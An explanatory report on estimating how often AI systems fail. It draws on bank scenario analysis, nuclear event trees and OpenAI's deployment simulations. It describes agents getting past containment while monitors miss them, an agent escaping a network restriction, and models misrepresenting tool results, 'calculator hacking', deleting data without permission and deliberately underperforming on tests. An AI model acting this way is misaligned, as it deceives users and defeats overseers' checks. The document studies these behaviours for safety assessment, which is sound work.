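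The wording of the question also matters. Bank workshops usually ask for a frequency such as "1 in 5 years", according to OSFI, Canada's banking regulator. In 2014, OSFI asked mathematicians for a better way to run these workshops because people show biases when they have to think in probabilities. For a service that handles 100,000 tasks a day, "1 in 50,000 tasks" and "twice a day" are the same frequency, but a rater may find one much easier to judge. If the question offers answer categories, they can influence the rating too. Aryza's *Scenario Governance*, an article by a software vendor, calls this effect partition dependence. For example, if the lowest category is "less than 1 in 1,000", few raters will give an estimate as low as one in a million.

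The Actuary's *Calculated Risk* describes a procedure meant to limit several of these biases. The organisers first collect evidence, including internal and external data, audit reports and case studies. They explain the scenario and the evidence to the experts in a workshop, so that everyone rates the same event. Each expert then gives estimates alone, such as the worst loss expected in five, 15 and 50 years, which makes it harder to defer to the group.

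Private ratings do not help when the experts share an interest in a low number. Managers could calculate in advance how much capital they would save by reducing a risk, which the 2003 working group saw as an advantage, but they could get the same saving by rating the risk lower. An AI company whose release date depends on the ratings has a similar incentive to keep them low. Naim has seen a few institutions use independent panels of experts who had no part in designing the scenario, though Baruh says such panels are difficult to assemble. A new panel also makes it harder to compare the ratings with earlier ones.

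Naim and Baruh are exploring whether AI could do some of the panel's work by searching for evidence against a rating. If experts put the chance of an attack that disrupts service for more than four hours at 5%, the search might find a report of hundreds of attacks on other banks. Someone must still check how many of those attacks disrupted service for more than four hours, because the rest do not meet the failure rule. Naim describes the tool as more of a research framework than a product.

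### Correcting a judgement with counts

The 2006 Basel rules required banks to check expert ratings against experience. *Scenario Analysis*, a chapter in a handbook on operational risk, quotes the requirement that assessments be "validated and reassessed through comparison to actual loss experience". The gamma-Poisson model gives a simple way to combine the two. It assumes that failures follow a Poisson distribution and describes the raters' belief about the failure rate with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. The combined estimate is:

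estimated frequency = (*w* × *r* + *K*) / (*w* + *N*)

Here *r* is the failure frequency the raters expect, *w* is the weight of their judgement expressed as a number of tasks, and *K* is the number of failures in *N* real tasks. Suppose the raters expect 2 failures per million tasks, and the developer gives their judgement a weight of 0.5 million tasks. The judgement then counts as 1 failure in 0.5 million tasks. After 1 million real tasks without a failure, the estimate is 1 failure in 1.5 million tasks, or 0.67 per million.

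The estimate also needs a range. In this example, the model's 95% upper bound is 2 per million, while the rule of three gives 3 per million from the real tasks alone. Including the staff's judgement lowered the bound, even though they expected failures, because a gamma distribution with so little weight puts much of its probability on rates close to zero. A developer should therefore report the bound from the counts alone next to the combined one.

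The weight can come from the raters' own uncertainty. If their standard deviation is *s*, the gamma distribution gives *w* = *r* / *s*², with both *r* and *s* measured in failures per million tasks and *w* in millions of tasks. Taking *s* as half the gap between the typical value and the upper bound, which fits the 2003 group's example, produces these estimates for raters who all expect 2 failures per million:

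| Raters' upper bound, per million | Weight of judgement | Estimate after 1 million tasks with no failures | Estimate after 1 million tasks with 6 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 million tasks | 0.22 per million | 5.6 per million |
| 6 | 0.5 million tasks | 0.67 per million | 4.7 per million |
| 3 | 8 million tasks | 1.8 per million | 2.4 per million |

Overconfident raters have the most influence. Raters who set an upper bound of 3 get 64 times the weight of those who set it at 10, and six real failures barely change their estimate. A developer can limit this by setting a maximum weight before collecting the counts. The raters also must not base their judgement on incidents that the developer later adds as data, or those incidents will count twice.

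Counting failures can't correct a judgement about an extremely rare failure. If staff expect one failure in a billion tasks and their judgement carries as much weight as a billion observed tasks, a million tasks without a failure lower the estimate by only 0.1%, so it still depends almost entirely on their opinion.

### Why regulators stopped accepting banks' own models

One developer could report 0.22 failures per million tasks and another 1.8 from the same million failure-free tasks, depending only on how confident their raters were. Banks had a similar problem. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) reported that a review of banks' models and the resulting capital requirements had found the Advanced Measurement Approach inherently complex, and that banks modelled risk in too many different ways for their results to be comparable. This had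 increased the variation in banks' risk calculations and weakened confidence in their capital ratios.

In its announcement the same day, the Basel Committee (2016) called modelling of operational risk for regulatory capital "unduly complex" and said that the AMA had left some banks with too little capital. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explained that capital requirements for operational risk had not covered some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that internal models had difficulty predicting some of the causes, including fines for misconduct. More generally, it warned that banks have an incentive to understate risks when their own models determine how much capital they need.

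The Committee replaced the AMA and the simpler options with a single formula. It multiplies a component based on the bank's income, which grows with the bank's size, by a factor that reflects the bank's own losses over ten years. In effect, the formula combines a measure of exposure with a record of past failures, and it does not use scenario ratings. It makes banks easier to compare, but it reacts slowly when a bank fixes an old problem or develops a new one.

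AI developers could not adopt such a formula directly, because no model stays in use long enough to build a ten-year record. They can still make their estimates easier to compare by publishing the counts, the exposure and the judgement separately, so that outsiders can weight them differently. Banks still use scenarios, which Naim says have become central to internal capital planning, resilience and recovery planning. Baruh adds that acceptance has been harder to win now that regulators no longer require the results, because some managers doubt the results are robust enough for critical decisions.

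### Event trees and the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers ask experts for smaller judgements. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely an accident is by following the sequences of events that could lead to it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's rise to the Apollo space programme and describes its later adoption in nuclear power, chemicals and aerospace. Two of the method's main tools are fault trees and event trees. An analyst builds a fault tree by working backwards from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that sequence.

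The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in October 1975, made these methods prominent in nuclear power. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT examined two American reactors in detail, using event trees to lay out the accident sequences and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Operating records could not have confirmed this estimate, because American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total.

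A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared the risk from reactors with that from meteorites. Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, had reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, so many engineers took its method more seriously after the accident.

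The study was therefore more useful for finding dangerous sequences than for its overall frequency. An AI developer can expect the same from an event tree. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000,000 tasks a month and attempts an unauthorised action in 1 of every 10,000. Containment, the set of technical restrictions on what the agent can reach, fails to block 1 attempt in 100. Monitoring then misses 1 in 20 of the actions that get through. The expected number of undetected unauthorised actions is:

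1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.05 a month

This is one every 20 months, so a developer would need years of operation to estimate the frequency by counting. But the agent makes about 100 attempts a month, which is enough to estimate quickly how often it tries, and the developer can test containment and monitoring with staged attempts.

### When safeguards fail together

The calculation uses a miss rate of 1 in 20 for monitoring, but this must be the rate among attempts that containment failed to block. An action disguised well enough to get past containment may also look harmless to the monitor. If monitoring misses half of these attempts, the calculation gives 0.5 a month, ten times as many.

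| Outcome for 100 attempts | Monitoring misses 1 in 20 containment failures | Monitoring misses half of containment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Containment blocks the action | 99 | 99 |
| Containment fails, monitoring detects the action | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Containment fails, monitoring misses the action | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Separate tests of the two safeguards could give identical results in both cases. If monitoring misses 5 of 100 attempts overall, 0.5 of those misses could fall among the containment failures and the other 4.5 among the blocked attempts. The monitor's overall recall would still be 95%. A developer who knows only the two separate failure rates can conclude only that the number of undetected actions is between zero and one a month.

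To measure the dependence, the developer has to test the monitor on attempts that got past containment. If containment fails 1 time in 100, about 5,000 staged attempts would produce 50 such cases. If the monitor missed 25 of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from about 36% to 64%, which would rule out a miss rate of 1 in 20. Switching off containment would provide cases faster, but most of them would be attempts that containment normally blocks, so the test would repeat the original mistake.

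In nuclear engineering, a common-cause failure is a single event that disables several safeguards. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled many safety systems because their cables ran through the same area. AI safeguards can also fail together. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems, and one expired password could stop both the monitor and the system that sends its alerts.

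Unlike a broken pipe, an AI agent can also try again. If each try had an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting past containment, an agent that tried ten times would succeed in almost 10% of cases. The developer would have to count tries instead of tasks, or estimate how often containment holds over a whole task. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a broader form of this problem, in which an AI system finds failure paths that the analyst never drew.

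OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026 shows how a sequence can branch after detection. An agent in a training run got past a network restriction. An alert followed, a person acknowledged it, the automatic stop failed, and staff stopped the run manually. In an event tree, each of these steps would have its own probability and delay. The manual stop's failure rate should be estimated for cases where the automatic stop has already failed. If both stops depend on the same software, that rate may be much higher than in a routine drill.

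### Near misses and simulator exercises

Analysts can use incidents that ended safely to estimate how often similar incidents will end badly. Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators closed off the leak in time. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to examine such events systematically and calculate how likely each one was to end in core damage. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives an estimate of the core damage frequency, even if no core was damaged.

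The agent in the example would get past containment about 12 times a year. If monitoring misses 1 in 20 of these cases, each one counts as 0.05 of an undetected action, which gives an estimate of 0.6 a year. A developer who knew only that 12 million tasks had produced no undetected action would get an upper bound of about three a year from the rule of three. The near-miss estimate is more informative, but its accuracy depends on the assumed miss rate. If monitoring actually misses half of these cases, the estimate should be six a year.

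The developer also has to detect near misses. A log that records only what the monitor detects omits the cases in which monitoring failed. Suppose the log shows six containment failures in a year. If the monitor misses 1 in 20 failures, it probably missed none that year, but if it misses half, it probably missed about six. The developer can look for missing cases by having people review a random sample of the actions that the monitor did not flag, or by checking the log against a separate record such as network traffic.

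People are often one of the safeguards, and the nuclear industry estimates their error rates partly from exercises in full-scale copies of control rooms. Several crews face the same simulated emergency, and observers record which crews take the necessary action in time. In an international study at the Halden simulator in Norway, 14 crews ran the same accident scenarios, and researchers compared their performance with predictions from several methods of estimating human error.

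Samples this small leave the error probability highly uncertain. If none of 14 crews makes an error, the 95% upper bound is still 19%, and if one does, it is about 30%. As with scenarios, adding new crews provides more information than running the same ones again. Operators in a simulator also expect an emergency, so they may react faster than they would on a night shift after months without an alarm.

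An AI company can run the same kind of exercise on the people who respond to its alerts. In an unannounced drill, it could send a realistic alert and check whether someone acknowledges it and stops the agent within a set time. If staff are too late in 2 of 30 drills, the estimated failure rate is 7%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 22%. The company can put this estimate into the event tree, but it should repeat some drills with the automatic stop disabled, because the manual stop matters most when the automatic one isn't working.

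### Adaptations for AI

Several researchers have tried to apply these methods to AI. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes a way to begin without data on AI failures. An analyst takes a "lookalike" distribution from a similar process, such as delays in ordinary warehouse automation, and adds a small probability of an extreme failure. As data on the AI system arrive, the analyst refits the distribution and checks whether its shape still matches the data.

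Perrier demonstrates this on an imaginary delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. All the parameters are assumed, including a chance of about 2% that the AI forecast goes badly wrong. Perrier models the dependence between the three stages in two ways. The first model links their distributions through correlations, and using AI at every stage lowers the average total from 12.97 to 11.83. In the second, the business moves between states such as normal operation and major failure, and using AI raises the average from 39.57 to 43.94. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes gets worse in both models, from 50 to 63 in the first and from 130 to 211 in the second.

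These results reflect the assumptions, since Perrier gave the AI versions rare extreme failures from the start. At least one assumption also doesn't do what Perrier intended. The "extreme" forecast errors average 3.74 percentage points, less than half the typical size of the ordinary errors, about 8 points. The correlation model also adds the forecast error, a percentage that can be negative, to the picking and delivery times, so a low forecast can appear to cancel a delay. The example shows how an analyst could set up such a calculation, but its numbers aren't based on any real AI system.

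Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research organisation, go further in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and ask experts for actual frequencies. They have applied their method mainly to cyberattacks by people who use AI. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They divide the probability of success into steps, much as in an event tree, and first estimate the risk without AI.

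The experts then estimate how AI would change these numbers. Murray and colleagues select about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. For each task, they ask how likely an attack step would be to succeed if that task were the hardest the attacker's AI could solve. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and answer again. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. A simulation combines the answers into a range for the yearly damage. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

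To save time, Murray and colleagues also have a language model play five cybersecurity experts and average their estimates. Naim considers this kind of use unstable and would use AI only to challenge human estimates. In SaferAI's tests, the simulated experts' estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. When Murray and colleagues compared estimates of harm on a full risk model, the simulated experts rated an AI that could solve a whole hacking benchmark as much less useful to attackers than the human experts did. If the humans are right, replacing them with the language model would understate the risk.

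Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice false numbers. They changed three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. They then compared the language model's estimates based on two similar benchmarks, which differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These checks show that a reviewer can notice a false number and that the estimates are fairly consistent, but not that attacks happen as often as the model predicts. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They refer to a companion paper for empirical validation of the cyber models, but leave comparison with later outcomes, for example through registered predictions and data from security companies, to future work.

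Dependence is a problem here as well. The probability of each attack step is correctly conditioned on the success of the earlier steps. But Murray and colleagues do not model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more of them. They also note that if tests underestimate what an AI system can do, perhaps because the system deliberately performs badly, every risk estimate based on those tests will be too low. Adding more models would not average out this error. They believe the method would also work for loss of control over AI, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

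Wisakanto and colleagues offer a workbook for assessing the full range of risks from a general-purpose AI system. The assessor starts from the system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. For each path, the assessor chooses a likelihood band and a severity band and records the evidence and assumptions behind them. The workbook combines these into a report card. The bands typically span an order of magnitude because there is too little history to support exact probabilities, and because engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates the way they can with a power grid.

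Bands represent uncertainty better than a figure such as 0.67 per million, but they are harder to prove wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues calibrate the estimates using test results and experience with comparable systems. This can correct the estimates for common steps in a path, but those for rare steps still depend on judgement. The uncertainty also grows with each step. If an assessor knows each of three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, their product can vary by a factor of 1,000, which is the difference between one failure a week and one in about 19 years.

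## Testing predicted frequencies against real use

A developer can find out how wrong its estimates are by recording them before a release and counting failures afterwards. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes a similar exercise in which a regulator writes new tests for a model and the developer predicts the results without running them. If the developer does little better than chance, its own evaluations are probably a poor guide to how the model will behave in new situations. Chan suggests comparing the developer's accuracy with that of a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size, but concedes that running more tests might be a simpler way to gain the same confidence.

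Williams and colleagues at OpenAI predicted how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the predictions with counts from real conversations after release. Their method, deployment simulation, takes recorded conversations and regenerates the next response with an unreleased model.

### How deployment simulation works

The developer picks user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic, because Williams and colleagues measure failures per assistant turn. For example, a user might have asked an older model to plan a trip and then, in a third message, asked for the total cost of the flights. If that third message is picked, the developer keeps the conversation through that message and deletes the old model's answer and everything after it.

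The new model then writes its own answer to the message. An automated audit searches a large collection of these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking. The developer adds any the audit finds to its list and freezes the instructions that a grader model will follow for each kind. The forecast is the share of simulated answers that the grader flags.

After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of the new model's real conversations. The developer checks whether its list left out an important kind of failure, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close each predicted rate was to the observed one.

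Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison between predicted and observed failure rates fair, but a match doesn't show that either rate is correct. If the grader misses half of all failures, the two rates can agree while both are half the true frequency.

The simulation also tests only one answer at a time, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If a new model tends to reinforce a user's delusion gradually over 20 turns, the simulation shows only how it continues a conversation the old model led. Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

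### The data and the competing forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Their 60 forecasts cover the three releases after GPT-5.

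The researchers used conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations by OpenAI employees, and any use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, or the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. They also excluded conversations with attached files because of technical limitations. An agent that handles a company's confidential files would therefore fall outside the data for more than one reason, and the accuracy of the forecasts for ChatGPT does not show how accurate forecasts for that agent would be.

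To test whether the simulation improved on simpler forecasts, Williams and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. The first assumed that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The second used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that the company selected because they had caused failures. These prompts cover nine of the categories, all of them types of disallowed content.

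Williams and colleagues had to convert the failure rates on these prompts into frequencies in use. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

log(rate in use) = *a* × log(failure rate on selected prompts) + *b*

They then put GPT-5.4's result into the formula. Three points are very few for fitting two parameters, and the conversion could go badly wrong. GPT-5.4 failed none of the selected prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the formula gave a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4.

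### Predicting whether failures become more common

The nine categories and three releases give 27 cases in which both methods could predict a rise or a fall. In 13 of them, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13, and the selected prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

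The simulation's advantage on large changes comes from five cases in which it was right and the prompts were wrong, with no cases of the reverse. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because the same categories recur across releases.

Three of the five cases concern extremist content, where the selected prompts produced no failures from any model. Williams and colleagues counted these ties as wrong predictions. The simulation had little evidence on extremism either. For GPT-5.1, it predicted a rise from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 turns, or from roughly one case to two in a sample of about 200,000. The observed rate rose almost eighteenfold. Excluding extremism, the simulation correctly predicted 9 of 10 large changes, and the prompts 7 of 10.

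Reports of the study often give only the percentages. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives 92% against 54% without the number of cases. In a forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute these percentages to their GPT-5.4 study, but only 4 of the 13 cases come from that release, and the other 9 come from releases they analysed retrospectively. The simulation was right 84% of the time for large changes across all 20 categories, but there is no comparable figure for the selected prompts.

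### Predicting how common failures will be

Across all 60 pairs, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. At that error, a developer who forecasts 10 failures per 100,000 turns might observe either 15 or about 6.7.

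These figures are less impressive than they seem, because some categories are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work about 120 times as often as it said it was in an evaluation, and any forecast that ranks such categories correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

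The forecasts for individual categories ranged from nearly perfect to badly wrong. These are some of the best and worst, in failures per 100,000 assistant turns:

| Failure | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
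| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method predicted that lying about tool results would become more common with GPT-5.4, and it became three times as common. A developer who assumed no change would have had no warning. But the forecasts for five of the 20 categories were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Williams and colleagues mostly use a measure of error that treats over- and underestimates alike. A safety case should give more weight to underestimates because they are more dangerous. Chan makes the same point about predictions in general, but warns that a regulator who penalises underestimates more heavily may encourage developers to overestimate.

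### The registered tests

On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and planned tests in an online archive. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming unchanged rates. They scored a forecast *p* against *K* failures in *N* turns with the formula:

loss = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The loss is small when the forecast made the observed count likely. For each of the 20 categories, the researchers subtracted the loss of the competing forecast, which assumes that nothing will change, from the loss of the simulation. They then averaged the differences. If neither method were better, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The researchers therefore calculated the average for all of the roughly one million ways to assign signs to the 20 differences. In 66% of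 these, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did, so the test provides no evidence that the simulation beats the competing forecast.

The simulation had a lower loss than unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories but a higher loss on average. It improved most on lying about tools and did worst by comparison on fabricated facts, and these two differences almost cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit, but unchanged rates would still have a slightly lower average loss without that category. The formula also gives common failures much more weight. An error of the same factor adds about 70 times as much to the loss for fabricated facts as for extremism, although extremist content may do more harm.

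Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the assumption of no change. The simulation came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This explains the result, but it isn't a fair test of the method, because choosing categories by how much they changed selects the ones where the assumption of no change was wrong. A developer also cannot know before release which ones those will be.

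A developer could also combine the two forecasts by multiplying the previous model's observed rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For harassment, the simulation alone predicted 36.5 failures per 100,000 turns and the combination would have given about 54, which is closer to the observed 63.4. For sexual content, the simulation alone predicted 92 and the combination would have given about 81, which is further from the observed 110. Across the nine categories of disallowed content with published figures for this calculation, the combination improves the forecast about as often as it worsens it.

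The timing of the forecasts also affects how strong the tests are as evidence. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the observed rates the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced these forecasts. But the public had already been using the model for weeks, so OpenAI could not have used them to decide on the release.

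Once they had seen the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the forecasts they were comparing with the simulation. An error in the code had made the selected prompts look less accurate than they were. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse. Correcting both mistakes weakened the case for the simulation. The one-sided p-values at each stage were:

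| Stage | Simulation against unchanged rates | Simulation against selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrected comparison with selected prompts has a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the simulation did better in 6 of the 9 categories. But Williams and colleagues made the correction after they saw the outcomes, and they say the result should not be called confirmatory. The forecasts OpenAI had before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

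### Calculator hacking

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for "calculator hacking", a failure that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. In the trip example, it might add up the flight prices in the browser and present the total as something it had looked up. Each case does little harm, but it misleads the user about where the answer came from.

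Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and found that it would have detected calculator hacking in advance. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the period. They call the result limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. According to OpenAI's announcement, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, so it was probably one of the easiest to find.

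For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate, underestimating the real rate by a factor of 3.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the simulation's error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

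An error this large matters for a safety case even though most forecasts were much closer. If a developer requires fewer than 10 failures per 100,000 turns, a 1.5-fold error would rarely change the decision about a forecast of 1.7, but a 21-fold error would reverse it. With only 60 pairs from one company's chatbot, nobody can reliably estimate how often such errors occur.

### How rare a new failure the audit can detect

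Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT above a certain frequency. They set that frequency by assuming that their audit of about 700,000 real conversations would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times.

A failure with a true frequency of 1 in 70,000 would occur ten times in such a sample on average, but chance would keep the count below ten almost half the time. They therefore looked for a frequency θ high enough to make this unlikely:

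P(Binomial(*N*, θ) < 10) ≤ 0.05 / 10

Here, 0.05 is the risk the researchers accepted of missing any new kind of failure. They divided it by ten because they assumed there would be at most ten new kinds. For 700,000 samples, θ is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A failure with that frequency would occur 20 times on average in the samples. The audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations, so if the assumptions hold, any new kind was rarer than θ.

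The weakest assumption is that the audit detects every kind of failure that occurs ten times in the sample. If it detected only half of the occurrences and still needed to detect ten, the threshold would double to about 0.006%. A larger sample would not help if the audit could not detect a certain kind of deception at all. The threshold also does not account for severity, and a kind of failure with a frequency just below it could occur almost 29,000 times in a billion answers.

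The 700,000 conversations became available only after the release. If an audit before release used the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, the same rule would give a threshold of 1 in 10,000. OpenAI gives a different limit in its announcement, where it says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that frequency, a sample of 200,000 contains one failure on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A developer should therefore not cite 1 in 200,000 as an upper bound on what the audit may have missed.

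### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use the same method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public dataset that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. WildChat's creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations.

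The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would do better 64% of the time, which is significantly better than chance. Companies also rarely show outside evaluators a model's private reasoning, which some of the graders use to recognise dishonesty. Hiding that reasoning raised the average error on the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference was not statistically significant.

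*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate. The method also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real rate, even though the old conversations came from models that did not behave this way.

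Sheahan and Carroll report much worse predictions for six categories they connect with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work. The errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures probably use different measures. Larger errors for these categories are plausible either way, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, while an agent may work through hundreds of steps.

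Outsiders can also use WildChat to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned answers. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented conversations, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly reflect common failures such as poor handling of uncertainty, in which case the match between the rankings is weak evidence about rare, severe failures. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking, but both graders may share this bias.

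An outside evaluator can therefore use public conversations to find common failures and estimate roughly how often they occur in ordinary chat, but would need better data to tell whether a rate is 5 or 10 per 100,000 turns. Sheahan and Carroll urge AI companies to check public datasets against their private records, which would show outsiders how much error to expect for each company's models.

### Forecasts for later releases

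Everyone who ran these validations worked at OpenAI, which also chose the categories, wrote the graders' instructions and holds the data. Later releases could extend the record. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) included forecasts from the same kind of simulation, but described the method as "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases.

OpenAI did not complete the comparison for that model. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the simulation had changed too much since April to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with real use. OpenAI instead used the new version of the simulation to simulate GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. This is a useful check of the simulation, but it is easier than a forecast because the conversations already come from the model's users.

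For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, OpenAI predicted about as much disallowed content as for GPT-5.5. It named four significant changes across its categories, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. It used a significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of tests, so if it tested about 20 categories as before, it should have expected about two false positives. The simulation showed no calculator hacking, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 is a reason to treat that result with some caution.

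OpenAI also simulated its employees' use of the models as coding agents. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, and reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. It does not give the rates needed to check how close the match was. Futurum Group's analyst note *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with its next flagship model, which drew about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

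The predicted rates for the same failure are not consistent across these documents. In April, OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 to violate its harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 turns. In July, it expected 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI ran both models through the July version of the simulation, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement therefore probably came from changes in how OpenAI measured the failure.

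## When the people or models that score the scenarios change

A measured failure frequency can rise or fall between two rounds because the grading has changed, even if the system has not. For the file-sending agent, a new rater might read the rule more strictly than her predecessor and count a leak whenever the agent mentions a confidential file by name. An experienced rater might stop noticing short quotations after reading thousands of transcripts of the agent's runs. The company hosting the grading model might replace it with one that flags more runs. The team might also amend the rule to cover links after the agent sends an outsider a link to a confidential file, a case nobody had foreseen.

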